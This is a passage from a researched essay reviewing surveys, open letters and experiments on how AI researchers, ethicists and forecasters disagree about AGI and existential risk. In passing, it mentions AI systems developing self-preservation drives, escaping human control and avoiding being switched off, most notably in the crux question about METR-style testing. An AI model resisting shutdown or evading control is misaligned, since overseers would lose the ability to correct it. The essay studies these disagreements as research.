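The cause could easily run the other way. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how to control it, and so will not know the terms. A person's surroundings could also produce both the disbelief and the unfamiliarity, since a student in a department that mocks the subject will hear few of the arguments and learn to mock it too. A survey that asks people only once what they know and believe cannot separate these explanations.

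People can accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had at most heard of the term for the reasoning behind that prediction. In Gates's interviews, 55 researchers accepted the argument that powerful AI would fail to do what its designers intended, and 30 of them had not previously heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Unfamiliarity with specialist terms is not limited to AI safety, since 41% of Field's experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

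Field also ran a small experiment, which could in principle have shown whether learning about the arguments makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell explaining the worry about AI's goals
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
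- a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the four readings produced similar results. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

Field takes the small shifts as evidence that these worldviews are robust. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion about unfamiliarity, because if people were unconcerned only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, reading them should have made some difference. The experiment is too small to settle the question. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. Gates's much longer conversations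 seem to have changed more minds, although there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed anyway.

Some respondents rejected the readings for lack of evidence, not because of unfamiliar terms. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. Both wanted evidence that AGI is coming, which more reading about instrumental convergence would not provide.

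All these figures come from the small share of people who answer surveys. About 90% of those Field invited did not take part. Researchers who think AGI is not worth their time may also skip a fifteen-minute survey about it, so disengaged people could be more common than his 42% suggests. Field accepts that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

### How far attitudes have moved

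No later survey has repeated Field's statement about distance, so any change can only be seen in answers to other questions. In the longest series of surveys, run by AI Impacts, researchers' combined date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, to 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, then reported that 2,778 researchers gave even odds of it by 2047, more than a decade earlier than in the 2022 survey. The researchers were surveyed in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts titled the results of its next round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

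The typical researcher did not immediately become more worried when timelines shortened. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date had become much earlier by 2023. The median rose to 10% only in the latest round. AI Impacts has varied the wording of this question, so small differences mean little.

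Critics object to both the sample and the questions in AI Impacts' surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are.

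O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran their own survey without asking for dates. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had posted papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. The answers date from June and July 2024, although the early report, *Visions, values, voices*, came out in 2025 and the paper in March 2026.

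Of these researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and someone who thinks it is inevitable might not expect it until 2300. Even so, AGI is no longer a fringe subject when half the field thinks it is inevitable.

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable had different worries from those who did not. Existential risk or the control of AI was the greatest worry for 5% of believers and 1% of disbelievers, while hype was the greatest worry for 2% of believers and 10% of disbelievers. But believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, the people who wanted to move quickly were those who saw AI as a controllable tool. So researchers who believe in AGI are not necessarily cautious, and some of those who take it most seriously may want to build it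 faster.

In the same survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was similar in universities and companies and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

Much of the remaining doubt is about methods more than dates. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's sample, only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it. A person with this view may expect AGI soon after some future discovery, or may not expect it at all. Either way, they have reason to doubt that studying today's systems would help with AGI.

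The clearest recent difference is between researchers at leading AI companies and academics. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, everyone at a leading AI company said that discussions of AI that could automate AI research were regular and encouraged at work. Academics more often said that they had given it little thought. The 25 interviewees also included former employees of the leading companies, three people from other firms and two from non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. These figures cannot be taken to represent the field, because the interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through a training programme in AI safety, and only 25 of the 182 people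 they invited accepted.

The people interviewed disagreed about why universities and companies differ on AGI. Company researchers said they had watched AI improve and had seen earlier objections fail. More sceptical participants answered that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers also said that people who believe strongly in AGI often leave universities to join companies. That would make universities more sceptical and companies less so even if nobody changed their mind, and it would leave the remaining students with fewer colleagues willing to discuss the subject.

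## The 2023 pause letter and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Before 2023, researchers who thought AGI was a fantasy could usually ignore the people who expected it. That became harder in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models. Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from AI ethics researchers, who had been warning about the technology for years.

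In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the main developers could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, and liability for harm that AI causes. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have applied to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

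The signatories mostly feared systems that did not yet exist. They wrote that companies were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. If a capable enough system could escape human control, safety work would have to come first, and waiting for proof of the danger might take too long. The letter gave no date for AGI. It described existing systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited a paper by Microsoft researchers and OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

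By 5 May 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that current methods will lead to AGI, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, also signed. Support for a pause was therefore not limited to people who expected AGI soon or belonged to the AI safety community.

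### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote listed research on the "profound risks" of AI with human-competitive intelligence. The first paper listed was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major argued that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. The letter therefore cited their paper in support of a claim about machine intelligence that they rejected. They responded on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded.

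They wrote that the people and companies deploying AI were already doing harm. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build their products. Synthetic media was spreading and reproducing old forms of oppression, and a few people were gaining more and more power. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" hid these harms. It exaggerated what the products could do, so people trusted them too readily, and it made the products look responsible for what their builders had done.

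They also objected to the letter's suggestion that society needed time to adapt. They argued that the race to build larger systems was a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for their products' output. They agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide the future of AI, but they did not want academics dependent on Silicon Valley's money to decide it either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

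The reply called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and described the Future of Life Institute, which had written the letter, as a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. In the same article, Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

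The reply went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked about propaganda and called for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal the reply itself endorsed. The criticism was fair about the workers and artists whose labour and data go into these systems, because the letter did not mention them. The critics also had a point about flattery, because the letter's evidence that AI was becoming human-competitive came from OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, both of which had a product to sell.

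The letter's signatories could flatter AI companies even while asking them to stop work for six months, because the companies could enjoy the compliment and ignore the request. None of the leading developers paused. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) concedes a similar point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, although he signed the letter and says his heart is mostly in AI safety. He observes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a later statement about extinction risk while continuing to race ahead.

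If the researchers who replied to the letter came to believe that AGI was five years away, they would have to stop calling the danger imaginary. They could still object to who was making the decisions and who was being harmed. So their refusal to debate on the letter's terms depended only partly on when they expected AGI to arrive.

### Shared beliefs and hardening camps

The complaint that talk of superintelligence is a distraction predates the letter. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The letter and then the extinction statement of May 2023 brought the dispute to a much larger audience. *Nature* soon published an editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and concluded that "fearmongering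 narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps have much more in common than their quarrel suggests. Both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Both want stronger regulation, often support the same policies, and see competitive pressure and weak accountability as causes of harm. They also worry that design flaws built into AI now will be hard to undo later. Their interests overlap too. If a culture war stopped regulators from acting, neither camp would get the regulation it wants, and both would benefit from progress on making AI systems do what people intend.

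Bristow and colleagues, who do not claim that the disagreement is only a misunderstanding, suggest that it stems partly from different views of how likely a loss of control is. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think this very unlikely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics researchers tend to prioritise those who are worst off. The disagreement about likelihood worsens the one about values, because someone who gives extinction a negligible chance will find it hard to see why anyone would spend money on preventing it in good faith.

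Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict to explain how such a disagreement hardens. A label such as "safety" or "ethics" bundles opinions about whether AI could escape control, whether recent progress is overhyped, and whether effective altruism is a good thing, though these opinions need not go together. When people hear one of them, they assume the rest. People with mixed views then have a reason to keep quiet, especially if each believes they are the only one in their community. As they fall silent or choose a side, each camp hears less from people who could explain the other fairly, and stereotypes become easier to believe. Bristow and colleagues call this ideological sorting, and they fear that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling.

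They do not measure sorting among AI researchers, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. But they did treat the subject as risky. Citing "the sensitivity of the topic", they withheld several references and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

Field's two clusters of belief overlapped, and Bristow and colleagues insist that there are more than two camps. One of the others, which Häggström calls AI accelerationism, holds that excessive caution is the main danger. Who sides with whom also depends on the question. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, Yann LeCun, an accelerationist in Häggström's scheme, argued the sceptical side with the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell (no relation to the Margaret Mitchell of the reply). If the question had been whether to regulate AI companies more strictly, she might have sided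 with their opponents, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

Häggström concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two camps to attack each other equally. He says safety researchers almost never complain to him about ethicists' work. This is partly an impression from private conversations, and Bristow and colleagues list contrary examples, in which people on the safety side described ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or gloated over the media attention their own ideas received. Safety researchers may also have had less reason to demand silence if they were already getting more coverage.

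Häggström thinks ethicists' arguments against existential risk are very weak, and he looks to their psychology to explain why they reject it. He suggests, for example, that people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He calls this speculative, and it may be true of some people. But an ethicist could just as easily say that wealthy technologists imagine extinction because they face no ordinary dangers, and Bristow and colleagues report that critics do say this. Such explanations give people a reason to stop listening before they have examined the argument.

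### How separate the two literatures are

Two recent studies of research papers give a less dramatic picture than the open letters. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two communities write about, using 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and a list of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

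Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worked from the titles and abstracts of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They compared how often each field used particular words, and used a language model to measure how similar the papers were in meaning. One of them also read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk, first from a list made for its own field and then from the lists for both. The second round showed where a paper in one field dealt with a risk from the other field's list.

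As one would expect, terms about racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition belonged almost entirely to ethics, while catastrophic risk and "backdoor" attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model, belonged to safety. The fields' methods also differed. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes out, a method ethics researchers had not taken up.

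But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven similar kinds of risk in both literatures, including systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, missing information about training data, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields often study the same problem for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations of how AI systems behave so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to use them to prevent the failure. The language of the abstracts has also become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This could reflect shared interests, or it could be partly due to AI writing tools, which make abstracts sound alike.

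Much of the overlap has little to do with AGI. The safety papers include a lot of ordinary engineering work, on problems such as noisy data and badly chosen models, that people could value regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive. Two people can agree that a benchmark is unreliable and still disagree completely about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. They assigned every paper to one field or the other from the start, so they could not count papers that belong to both.

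Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from a list of safety terms and how many from a list of ethics terms. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched terms from both lists. They then scored authors by their papers and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp.

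That figure probably exaggerates the division. Two people who write a paper together both get part of their score from it, so they tend to end up in the same camp automatically. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this does not correct the problem, because shuffling removes the link between co-authors' scores. They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both lists. (One stray keyword is enough to put an author in this mixed group, so the share who work seriously in both fields is probably lower.)

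Their other results suggest a more modest gap. They traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the camps, but the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

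Researchers who seldom write papers together, such as heart surgeons and dermatologists, are not necessarily avoiding each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "disengagement" for something more deliberate, in which people refuse to compare the two agendas, answer hard questions by saying that everyone should focus on the technical work, or dismiss the dispute as personal drama. This reduces conflict for a while but leaves caricatures uncorrected. They do not estimate how common it is, and counts of shared keywords and co-authors cannot be used to measure it.

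### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The ethicists' complaint holds only if attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. It would do so if people had a fixed amount of concern about AI. But as Häggström points out, alarm about one danger could also make people take the whole subject more seriously, which might help both causes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 members of the public. They preregistered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control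 group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third.

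The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, while the rise in the third was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

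In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment would probably have detected a fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi therefore seem right to say that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, at least of this kind.

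Neither of them had an obvious wish to help the safety camp. Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes existential risk seriously called that phrase "totally inappropriate" but accepted the finding, and argued that any bias Hoes had would have pushed her towards the opposite result. Bristow and colleagues call people like Hoes "surprising validators", who are persuasive because they report something their own side would not be expected to welcome.

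Häggström describes two earlier tests with similar results. Grunewald found that several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially between the open letters of spring 2023 and the end of the year. However, GPT-4 came out at the same time as the letters and could have raised interest in AI in general. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems.

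None of the experiments tests the complaint's claims about money and power. A survey participant can give both extinction and bias a high rating, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in AI ethics say that the safety camp has placed sympathetic people in influential positions, recruited students more effectively and persuaded governments to see AI through its concerns. Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion about risks a few minutes after people had read headlines. Legislators might react differently after a year of meetings with advisers who care mostly about extinction.

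Some people who want the public to care about AI risk have come to doubt that extinction warnings work, for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that the warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms, whether or not they agree with ethicists about what matters most.

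### Proposals for cooperation and the trouble with "long-term"

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two groups well before the pause letter. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. He proposed that people who wanted AI to benefit society should work together, whether they focused on the near or the long term, and argue instead with those who pursued AI mainly for its intellectual interest.

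In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected, and that researchers working on one had good reasons to take the other seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh later signed the pause letter as head of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Critics still saw the letter as the work of a single faction, and few readers can have known about his years of arguing for cooperation.

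In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) offered a more practical idea borrowed from law. In an "incompletely theorised agreement", people support the same decision without agreeing on the principles behind it, as when two judges reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, the pause letter and the reply to it both called for watermarks on synthetic media. One camp could support a watermarking law to protect artists and voters now, and the other as practice in controlling more powerful systems.

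Such agreements work best for measures that both sides already want. They are less useful for deciding how to divide a budget or whether to stop training large models, because in those decisions people's reasons determine how much they are willing to give up.

These proposals describe the camps as caring about the near term and the long term, which Häggström thinks has become misleading. He writes that in 2020 and 2021 people usually measured timelines to the decisive advances in AI in decades, but by 2024 often in single-digit years. He suggests dropping the word "long-term", since it makes little sense for something that many leading experts think may happen within the decade. Bristow and colleagues object to both terms for other reasons. They argue that bias and discrimination are not just near-term problems, because they will not go away soon. Calling them near-term can also make the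 people who work on them sound short-sighted, while "long-term" makes the other side sound wise.

Häggström's argument will not persuade everyone, since someone who expects AGI in 2090 may see nothing wrong with the label "long-term". But if he is right about the dates, the dispute changes. When the danger seemed generations away, people could reasonably disagree about how much to sacrifice for people not yet born. If it could arrive within ten years, the possible victims include everyone the ethicists are trying to protect today, and concern no longer depends on longtermism. For this reason, Häggström has become less keen on using longtermist arguments in public. The remaining disagreement is mostly a factual one about whether AI could escape human control and how soon.

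Shorter timelines could also make cooperation harder, because people who expect AGI in five years want money, talent and new laws at the same time as everyone else. If they expected it in eighty years, they could agree to deal with bias first and extinction later.

Some critics reject attempts to bring the two sides together, though Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority. If one side is mistaken, or is helping companies avoid responsibility, compromising with it may be worse than quarrelling. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, accept that confrontation can be useful when compromise would weaken regulation or give companies an easy way to look responsible. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethicists would cooperate only if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

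## An experiment in which sceptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks

In the spring of 2023, while AI ethicists and safety researchers were answering each other in open letters, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks trying to work out why together, with the help of moderators. They finished almost as far apart as they had started. The experiment gives some idea of how much disagreement remains when people engage with each other.

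### The tournament that came first

The institute had already tried once, with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. The organisers therefore also rewarded participants for persuasive arguments.

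The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had four months to discuss their reasons, but neither group changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Readers of the results suspected that the participants had not engaged properly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely met the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part and thought AI was underrated, described the opposite problem. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where people worry a lot about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people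 considered recent progress hype, and he was not ready to argue with them when he met some.

### Twenty-two people and 35 video calls

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the second attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024). They published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The researchers chose eleven people from the tournament for the sceptical side. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the "concerned" side, the researchers looked for eleven people likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research and also funded this study, then searched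 more widely for safety researchers and for generalists who knew AI well.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

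During April and May 2023 the participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators stepped in a few times when forum exchanges became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent readings or sessions on the sceptical case for the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

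The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics' change is too small to interpret, and their mean forecast moved in the opposite direction, from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but their stated reasons are weak evidence that the debate persuaded them. Three credited the political reaction to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which does sound like a result of the debate. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group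 that made forecasts twice without debating in between, so the effect of the debate itself could be close to zero.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

If Alexander's suspicion was right, the gap should have narrowed once people understood the other side's case. To check whether they did, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. Concerned participants listed the same points for the sceptics' side. Sceptics also knew that the other side feared commercial pressure on AI companies and thought that nobody knew how to make AI pursue what people intend.

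People can name an argument without understanding why others find it persuasive, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with how well the concerned group understood their views. Six of the concerned group were satisfied with the sceptics' understanding and three were dissatisfied. One sceptic summarised the concerned group's case as a member of that group might, including a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion; "moderate" seems right for a survey of 22 people. Still, it is hard to argue that these sceptics were unconcerned because they hadn't heard the arguments.

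### How to score a crux

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events, or "cruxes", that would bring their views together. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the best into 33 questions. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions concerned events by 2030. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would become if it happened.

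A good crux has to be fairly likely as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by probability, these average 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The average has to match the current forecast, because someone who expects their forecast to be higher later, on average, should raise it now.

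The score measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove. The published figures fit the usual measure from information theory, called entropy. For a forecast *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero when a person is certain and largest at 50%. Using logarithms to base 10, the participant starts with an entropy of 0.2442. The average after learning the answer is 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), or about 0.2315. The answer therefore removes about 0.0127, which is 5% of the original uncertainty. An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

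Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to resemble a typical result. When they took each person's best question, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if, by 2030, AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance of happening, so the question scored very low as a crux.

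Several popular topics of public debate also scored zero for the median person on each side, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. Ten said that catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said it would be less likely and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove that dangerous AI was close.

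### Why the best shared crux closes only 5% of the gap

Resolving a question that matters to one person may not bring two people closer to agreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues rescored each question for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

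The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would converge only if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried. To calculate the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates of the chance of a positive finding into one of about 22%. They report that the gap would fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%, a percentage that comes from their logarithmic score. A plain weighted average of the two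 possible gaps is about 21.7 points, so the reduction is closer to one point.

The expected narrowing is so small partly because of arithmetic. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed, because each person's average future forecast has to equal their present one. The gap shrinks only because the combined estimate of 22% is lower than Yael's 31.5%. If the combined estimate is right, Yael underestimates the chance of receiving reassuring news. Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar point about the sceptics, whose low forecasts limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of it later rising above 1%.

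The 5% is an average over what people expect to learn, so it doesn't limit how far evidence could move their forecasts. If testers found the three abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of, and more evidence could emerge in the decades between 2030 and 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would respond if several of these events happened together, as they well might.

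The answers may not be reliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about growing numbers of deaths, their median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than the forecast they had started with. They also tended to say that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, although three of them had just lowered theirs because of the political reaction to AI.

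Different expectations for the next few years do not explain most of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a median 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, so they did not expect slower progress in every area. The widest gap was on whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group's median forecast was 80%, and the sceptics' was 10%. Yet this was one of the questions that scored zero for the median person in both groups, so settling it would not have brought them closer.

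### Each side would listen to its own

Among the questions with answers due by 2030, each group's highest-scoring one was about whether people like them would change their minds.

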